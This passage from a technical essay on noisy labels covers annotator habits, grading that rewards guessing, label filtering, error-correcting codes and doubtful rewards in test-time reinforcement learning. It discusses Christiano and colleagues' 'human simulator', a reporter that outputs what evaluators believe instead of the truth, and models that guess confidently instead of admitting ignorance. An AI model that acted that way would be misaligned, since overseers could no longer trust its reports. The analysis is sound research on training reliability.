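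These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and they say it is plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

They are also fairly optimistic about human mistakes. If something else in training favours the direct translator, training can still produce it despite a few false labels. How many depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable. To get closer to that rate, a trainer could penalise an answer only when the evaluator is confident that another is clearly better, or have a second AI system point out how the evaluator might be wrong. The evaluator would then leave more cases unlabelled. The trainer could also look for the few labels that most influence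 the reporter and recheck them.

Another reply is that real models aren't fully capable in Friedl and colleagues' sense. The small networks that memorised false sums, for instance, still kept a working mechanism for addition. A model might similarly learn to answer honestly and store the evaluator's mistakes as exceptions. We would need experiments to find out what it would then say in cases that nobody can check. The theorems also cover only training based on a model's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest methods that examine its internal workings.

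### Learning the annotators' habits

An older experiment shows that models can pick up the habits of the people who write their training data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT on three sets of language questions written by paid annotators. Adding the annotator's identity to each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and by less than two points on the other two sets.

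The model could also often tell from the text alone who had written an example, especially if that person had written many of them. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 points lower on questions by people whose work was not in the training data than on a random sample of the same size.

Geva and colleagues tested whether those authors had simply written harder questions. For each of the most productive authors, they kept all of that person's questions out of the training data, then added 10% to 30% of them. Accuracy on the author's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on two of the datasets, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the author's habits rather than a difficult skill. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples written by 380 people.

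These annotators wrote both the questions and the answers, so the model was learning their style rather than their false beliefs. The result is therefore only indirect evidence for the human simulator. It still shows that a test set written by the same people as the training data can hide the problem, and Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets.

Evaluators may not know their own judgments well either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and the people missed 91% of the swaps. Language models acting as judges detected nearly all the swaps when their earlier reasoning was available, but missed more than half when Wu removed it.

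Wu also trained reward models on increasingly corrupted labels. The strength of the reward signal halved when between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupt. (Random flips would halve the factor 1 − 2δ at 25%, which is within this range.) Yet the usual measure of a reward model, the share of comparisons it gets right, barely changed, so a trainer relying on that measure could miss the damage. Published figures on agreement between evaluators would reveal little either, because most major papers on learning from human feedback don't report any, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026).

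### Grades that reward guessing

A model faces the same problem as the evaluator when it doesn't know the answer to a test question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading tests encourages models to make things up. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *c* of being right earns *c* points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever *c* is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

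For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it admits what it doesn't know, it gets 60 right and none wrong, and ranks lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

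c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its formula.) With a threshold of 75%, the model that always guesses would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that admits ignorance would still score 60.

Other researchers had already proposed penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, so that a model can adjust its caution, and that the change should apply to the main tests developers use to compare models. A few extra tests for made-up answers would not outweigh all the others. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score it below a reasonable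 answer containing invented facts.

Many of a model's guesses come from gaps in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a text appear only once, a model trained on it can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training, even if everything in the text is true. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but only if the grading doesn't penalize that answer.

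Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not test the effect by changing the grading and retraining a model. Still, the same incentive exists in reinforcement learning with a verifier that returns 1 or 0. GRPO makes a lucky guess more likely and penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong guess. Human feedback may create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, notes that annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

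Recent models still seldom say when they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in only 24.7% of their wrong answers. That was more often than in their right answers (11.1%), but 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were wrong. Some questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or place they were about. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions and mentioned the missing information or said what they had assumed in only 27.

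## When is a blank better than a doubtful label?

A trainer who doubts a label can delete it, leaving a known gap instead of a possible error. If the trainer knows how often such labels are wrong, deleting them wastes information that could be kept by giving them less weight. Deleting them is better when nobody knows the error rate, or when the errors follow a pattern that the model would otherwise learn. In recent experiments with rewards, models often did better without the doubtful labels, and usually better still when the trainer kept only the most reliable of them.

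### Erasing suspect symbols

A code can repair any damage for which 2 × errors + erasures is less than its minimum distance. Reed–Solomon codes, which protect data on discs and in QR codes, have efficient decoders that reach this limit, as *Algorithmizing the Multiplicity Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2021) notes. Suppose a symbol has probability *q* of being wrong. Erasing it always uses one unit of distance. Keeping it uses two units if it is wrong and none if it is right, or 2*q* on average. Erasing therefore uses less distance on average when *q* is above one half.

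This rule suits symbols that can take many values. If a symbol can take only two values and is probably wrong, the decoder should flip it rather than leave it blank.

The average also doesn't settle every case. Suppose a message has three suspect symbols, each wrong with probability 40%, and no other damage. If the minimum distance is 4, erasing all three always works, while keeping them works only if at most one is wrong, which happens 65% of the time. If the minimum distance is 3, three erasures are too many to correct, so keeping the symbols is better. The best number of erasures depends on how much other damage there is, which is unknown at decoding time.

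Forney's solution from the 1960s, generalised minimum distance decoding, tries several cut-offs for what counts as suspect. Suppose a sender transmits a serial number with enough check digits that any two valid numbers differ in at least three places, and sends each digit four times. The receiver takes the most common of the four copies. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo point out that stopping there treats a digit with one copy that differs the same as a digit that was almost tied.

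Now suppose that noise damages five copies, changing three copies of one digit to the same wrong value and two copies of another digit, which leaves the second digit tied. If the receiver erases only the tied digit, the remaining error and the erasure use up all three units of distance, and decoding may fail. If it erases both digits because the copies of each disagree, it uses two units and recovers the number.

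Erasing only the tied digits is sometimes better than erasing every digit with a dissenting copy. If the same five damaged copies had produced two ties and one digit with a single dissenting copy, erasing the ties would use two units, while erasing all three digits would use three.

The receiver can try both cut-offs. Averaged over the two, each damaged copy uses at most half a unit of distance. Five damaged copies therefore use at most 2.5 units on average, so they use fewer than three under at least one cut-off. The receiver can recognise the right result because only the true number disagrees with fewer than six of the received copies. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the general limits. In this example, taking the most common copy without erasing any is guaranteed to work for up to three damaged copies, and Forney's method for up to five.

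### Weighting a doubtful label

A learner that knows each label's error rate has a better option than keeping or erasing. Suppose several reviewers mark the same patch, they err independently, and half of all patches work. Bayes' rule then gives each mark a weight of

log((1 − q) / q),

where *q* is the reviewer's error rate. The learner adds the weights of the "works" marks, subtracts those of the "fails" marks, and approves the patch if the total is positive. With natural logarithms, a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.41. A reviewer who is wrong half the time gets zero, the same as a blank. A reviewer who is wrong 80% of the time gets −1.39 and is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time.

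On average, this learner never does better by discarding a mark, because it already ignores marks that carry no information. But keeping a mark may help very little. Suppose one careful reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and four hurried reviewers are each wrong 40% of the time. The table shows the share of patches judged correctly, first if the hurried reviewers err independently, and then if they all make the same mistakes.

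| How the learner uses the marks | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer only | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| All five count equally | 75.2% | 60.0% |
| Weighted by error rate, assuming independence | 80.5% | 60.0% |

A learner that weights all five reviewers correctly is half a point more accurate than the careful reviewer alone. One that trusts them all equally is almost five points less accurate than the careful reviewer, so it would do better if the four hurried reviewers' labels were left blank. If the hurried reviewers make the same mistakes, even correct error rates don't help, because the learner counts one opinion four times and that opinion outvotes the careful reviewer whenever they disagree.

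Adding noisy labels can also make the result worse when the trainer corrects for known error rates but doesn't give the worst labels less weight. Van Rooyen and Williamson proved a guarantee for training sets that mix several kinds of damaged label, in which the trainer corrects the loss for each kind and then averages over all the examples. The possible error grows with the average square of the largest corrected loss. If a mistake has a loss of 1, this square is 1 for clean labels, 1.8 for labels with a 20% flip rate and 9 for labels with a 40% flip rate. Adding 100 labels with a 40% flip rate to 100 clean ones therefore weakens the guarantee, and it takes more than 700 of them to improve on the clean labels alone. At a 20% flip rate, adding any number of labels strengthens the guarantee.

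### Filters that delete suspected errors

Trainers rarely know the error rate of each label, so many methods estimate which labels are wrong and remove them. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, split the training set into four parts. They trained each of three kinds of classifier on three of the parts and used it to predict the labels in the fourth, then repeated this for each part. A majority filter deletes an example if at least two of the classifiers predict a different label from the one it has, and a consensus filter deletes it only if all three do.

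They tested the filters on five datasets after swapping some labels between classes that experts considered easy to confuse. One dataset had 3,063 training examples of satellite measurements, covering 11 types of land cover. With 435 labels swapped, the filters performed as follows.

| Filter | Correct labels deleted | False labels kept | Accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
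| None | 0% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Consensus | 7% | 42% | 82.8% |
| Majority | 20% | 18% | 85.0% |

The majority filter deleted about 357 false labels and 538 correct ones, but it still raised accuracy by 8.5 points, to within about two points of the accuracy without added errors. Losing 1.5 correct labels for each false one removed is worthwhile if a false label does as much harm as three or more missing ones, as it does with random flips between two classes. Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful and the consensus filter when they are scarce. Neither helps once the labels are too poor to train a good filter. On a set of credit applications with a 40% error rate, a linear classifier was less accurate with the consensus filter than without a filter.

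Methods for neural networks more often use the loss during training. A network usually fits correct labels before false ones, so a label whose loss stays high is suspect. *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) describes Co-teaching, a method that trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest losses and passes them to the other for training. At first both networks use every example, but they keep a smaller share as training continues because the risk of memorising false labels grows.

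Yue and Jha's method records the loss of every example throughout training and groups the resulting curves. It then deletes the examples whose losses stayed high and trains a new model on the rest. They report gains of more than 10 points in class-averaged accuracy when about 20% of labels were wrong. At lower error rates, the average losses of true and false labels overlap more, which makes a cut-off harder to choose. The method also depends on the network learning true labels first, which did not happen in Liu and Lu's experiments with small networks.

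A trainer can also delete only the label and keep the input. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) splits the data by loss and treats the suspect part as unlabelled. Its networks then predict labels for these examples and train on the predictions. This keeps a record of which examples lack trusted labels and uses the information in the inputs, but a confident wrong prediction can introduce a new error in place of the one the trainer removed.

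### When a filter deletes the truth

An unusual example with a correct label looks much like a mislabeled common one. Brodley and Friedl's clearest failure came on a dataset of 3,833 days in an Australian fire district, labeled from 1 (no fire) to 8 (a severe fire). Before they added any errors to the 3,453 training days, the majority filter deleted 95% of the days with fires but only 16% of the days without.

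| | Days without a fire | Days with a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,481 | 972 |
| After the majority filter | 2,096 | 49 |

How often the filter deleted a label depended on the label itself. If it deleted labels at these rates among days the model couldn't tell apart, a day with a 50% chance of fire would appear to have a 6% chance. A decision tree's measured accuracy still rose after filtering, because a model that always predicts no fire is right on about 70% of days. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the measurements could not distinguish the grades of fire or that the grades were too subjective, so some of the deleted labels may have been wrong, but a model could hardly learn to predict fires from the remaining data.

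Filters can also make systematic errors worse. Suppose 30 of 100 patches with confident descriptions work, and reviewers pass all the working ones and 40% of the broken ones. They mark 58 patches "works", 28 of them wrongly, and correctly mark the other 42 "fails". A classifier trained on these marks predicts "works" for any such patch. A filter based on it would keep all 28 false marks and delete all 42 correct "fails" marks. The problem would not show up on a test set marked by the same reviewers.

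Here it is safer to delete marks based on the input rather than the mark itself. If the trainer removes all 100 marks, the deletion doesn't depend on whether a patch works, though the model has to extrapolate from patches with other descriptions. Removing only the suspicious "works" marks would make these patches look worse than they are.

### Easy labels or unreliable ones?

The same choice arises when a task is too hard for people to label reliably. The trainer can leave the hard cases blank and train only on easy ones, or use unreliable labels for the hard cases and hope the model learns something better than the labels.

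In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions, such as primary-school science, and tested them on harder ones, including university-level questions. The models often did nearly as well as models trained on correctly labelled hard questions. Labels for hard questions also cost more and contain more errors, so Hase and colleagues concluded that a trainer who cares only about hard questions may still do better to collect easy ones.

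Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested training on unreliable labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a large model on a much smaller model's answers, mistakes included, and the large model usually became more accurate than the small one. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance. This required an extra loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping confident answers even when they contradicted the labels, which amounts to giving suspect labels less weight. The approach worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

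Both results rely on what the larger model learned in pretraining. Labels mainly teach it which of its existing abilities to use, and they can do this despite a few gaps or scattered errors. Both approaches can still produce Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, a model that outputs what people would believe. Labels on easy questions don't penalise it, and predictable mistakes in unreliable labels reward it. Neither experiment shows what happens on questions that no person can check, because the researchers needed correct answers to measure the results.

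A trainer with a fixed budget can also choose between many cheap labels and a few good ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies this choice on language tasks from experiments by Burns and colleagues. Depending on the conditions, it was best to spend the whole budget on cheap labels, all of it on good ones, or some on each. The mixture did best in the intermediate conditions, where it gave higher accuracy for the same money than either kind alone.

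### Doubtful rewards

By 2026, researchers were testing the same choice in reinforcement learning, using labels from the model itself. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times. The trainer treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every answer that matches it.

These rewards can be much more accurate than the labels used to compute them. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one run, only 37% of the most common answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because when the most common answer is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly gets no reward. The effect weakens as the model's answers become less varied. In a longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

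Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, compared false labels directly with missing ones. They trained models on maths problems, using the model's most common answer to each as the label. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the model's mistakes reinforced themselves. When they instead checked each label against the true answer and gave questions with false labels a weight of zero, training stayed stable. This required the true answers, so the experiment isolates the harm of false labels but doesn't offer a practical method.

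A trainer without the true answers needs other evidence about which labels to trust. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a small language model turn each solution into a Python program. If the program's output matched the solution's answer, that answer counted as several votes instead of one.

Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier passed were right, yet the extra votes improved on ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. The largest relative gain came with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a 2024 competition, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Figures for a Llama model imply that the verifier passed about 59% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones, so a pass was useful evidence that an answer was right. Most of the answers it passed were still wrong because most of the model's answers were wrong.

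Ignoring every answer that failed the check was less reliable than giving verified answers extra weight, and could undo the gain. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 times and a particular wrong answer five times, and the verifier can't translate the right solution properly, so it passes only one of the 30 right answers but all five wrong ones. If a verified answer counts as five votes, the right answer wins 34 to 25. If only verified answers count, it loses five to one, because hard filtering discards the evidence of how often the model gave each answer. But weighting still needs some signal from the verifier, and Liao and colleagues found that a very weak verifier made the labels less stable than plain voting.

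### Where to spend on trusted labels

A few correct labels can help a lot if the trainer chooses them well. Wang and colleagues measured how much a false label distorts training by comparing the advantages GRPO computes from it with those it computes from the true answer. They squared the differences for all the answers to a question, added them up and took the square root.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which five share one mistake, two are right and one is wrong in another way. Treating the common mistake as correct gives a gap of 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight answers is right, the gap is 2.8. Buying the true label then has the same effect as a blank, because every answer gets zero. The model stops reinforcing its mistake but has nothing to learn from. If the most common answer is right, the gap is zero and the money spent on the label is wasted.

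Nobody can calculate this gap before getting the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activity, the lengths of its answers and how much they agreed. Their method, CARE, got true labels for the 20% of questions with the largest predicted gaps. It kept the most common answer as the label for the 10% to 25% of questions where that answer seemed most reliable, and weighted those labels by their estimated reliability. It dropped the rest, more than half of the questions. The table gives average scores on six maths tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

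| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Most common answer for every question | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, most common answer for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Buying true labels for a random 20% of the questions barely changed the scores and didn't prevent the later collapse, because the false labels on the other questions still drove training. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 20% with true labels, the models did better. This is the most direct evidence that blanks can be better than doubtful labels. But removing the reliable self-generated labels from CARE made it perform worse, so some doubtful labels are worth keeping.

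The best share of doubtful labels to keep depended on the model. For the smallest model, keeping more than 10% let in too many errors. Wang and colleagues set this share by hand, and they tested only maths and logic problems on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Other studies support targeted checking. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker to a small language model, to estimate how often the checker is wrong. Correcting the rewards with this estimate raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers because of their format. In Zhang's study of lenient programming tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false rewards. For some faults, occasionally using a perfect verifier during training has a similar benefit.

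Wrong reference answers are harder to fix. Zhu and Kang tried a correction for noisy rewards on BIRD, the set of database questions with many human errors. Their models were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

A trainer should also check whether suspect labels are actually wrong. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 maths answers that other researchers had marked as wrong and found that eight were right. They then had language models list every valid answer to each problem and compare the list with the answer marked as wrong, and they refined the instructions whenever a manual check found a mistake. The final manual check found no errors in 100 examples, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. For BIRD, one researcher corrected each question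 and another verified the correction.

### A procedure for doubtful labels

These results suggest the following order of steps for a trainer with some doubtful labels and a small budget for trusted ones.

1. Check a random sample of the labels against the truth, including some that look fine. Record how often each kind of label is wrong and whether the errors depend on anything the model can see.
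2. If the errors look random and independent, keep the labels and weight them by their error rates. If the rates are too uncertain to set weights, drop the least reliable sources.
3. If the errors follow a visible pattern, drop all the labels on the affected kind of input, whatever they say, and keep a record of the gap. Then buy trusted labels for a random sample of those inputs, so that the model has some evidence there.
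4. In reinforcement learning, spend the rest of the budget on questions where the doubtful label probably rewards a mistake and the model sometimes finds the right answer. Leave out the other doubtful questions unless there is good evidence for their labels.
5. Compare the share of each answer before and after any deletion, and test the model on trusted labels that include the kinds of case it removed. If rare answers have almost disappeared, as the fires did, restore them or have someone check them.
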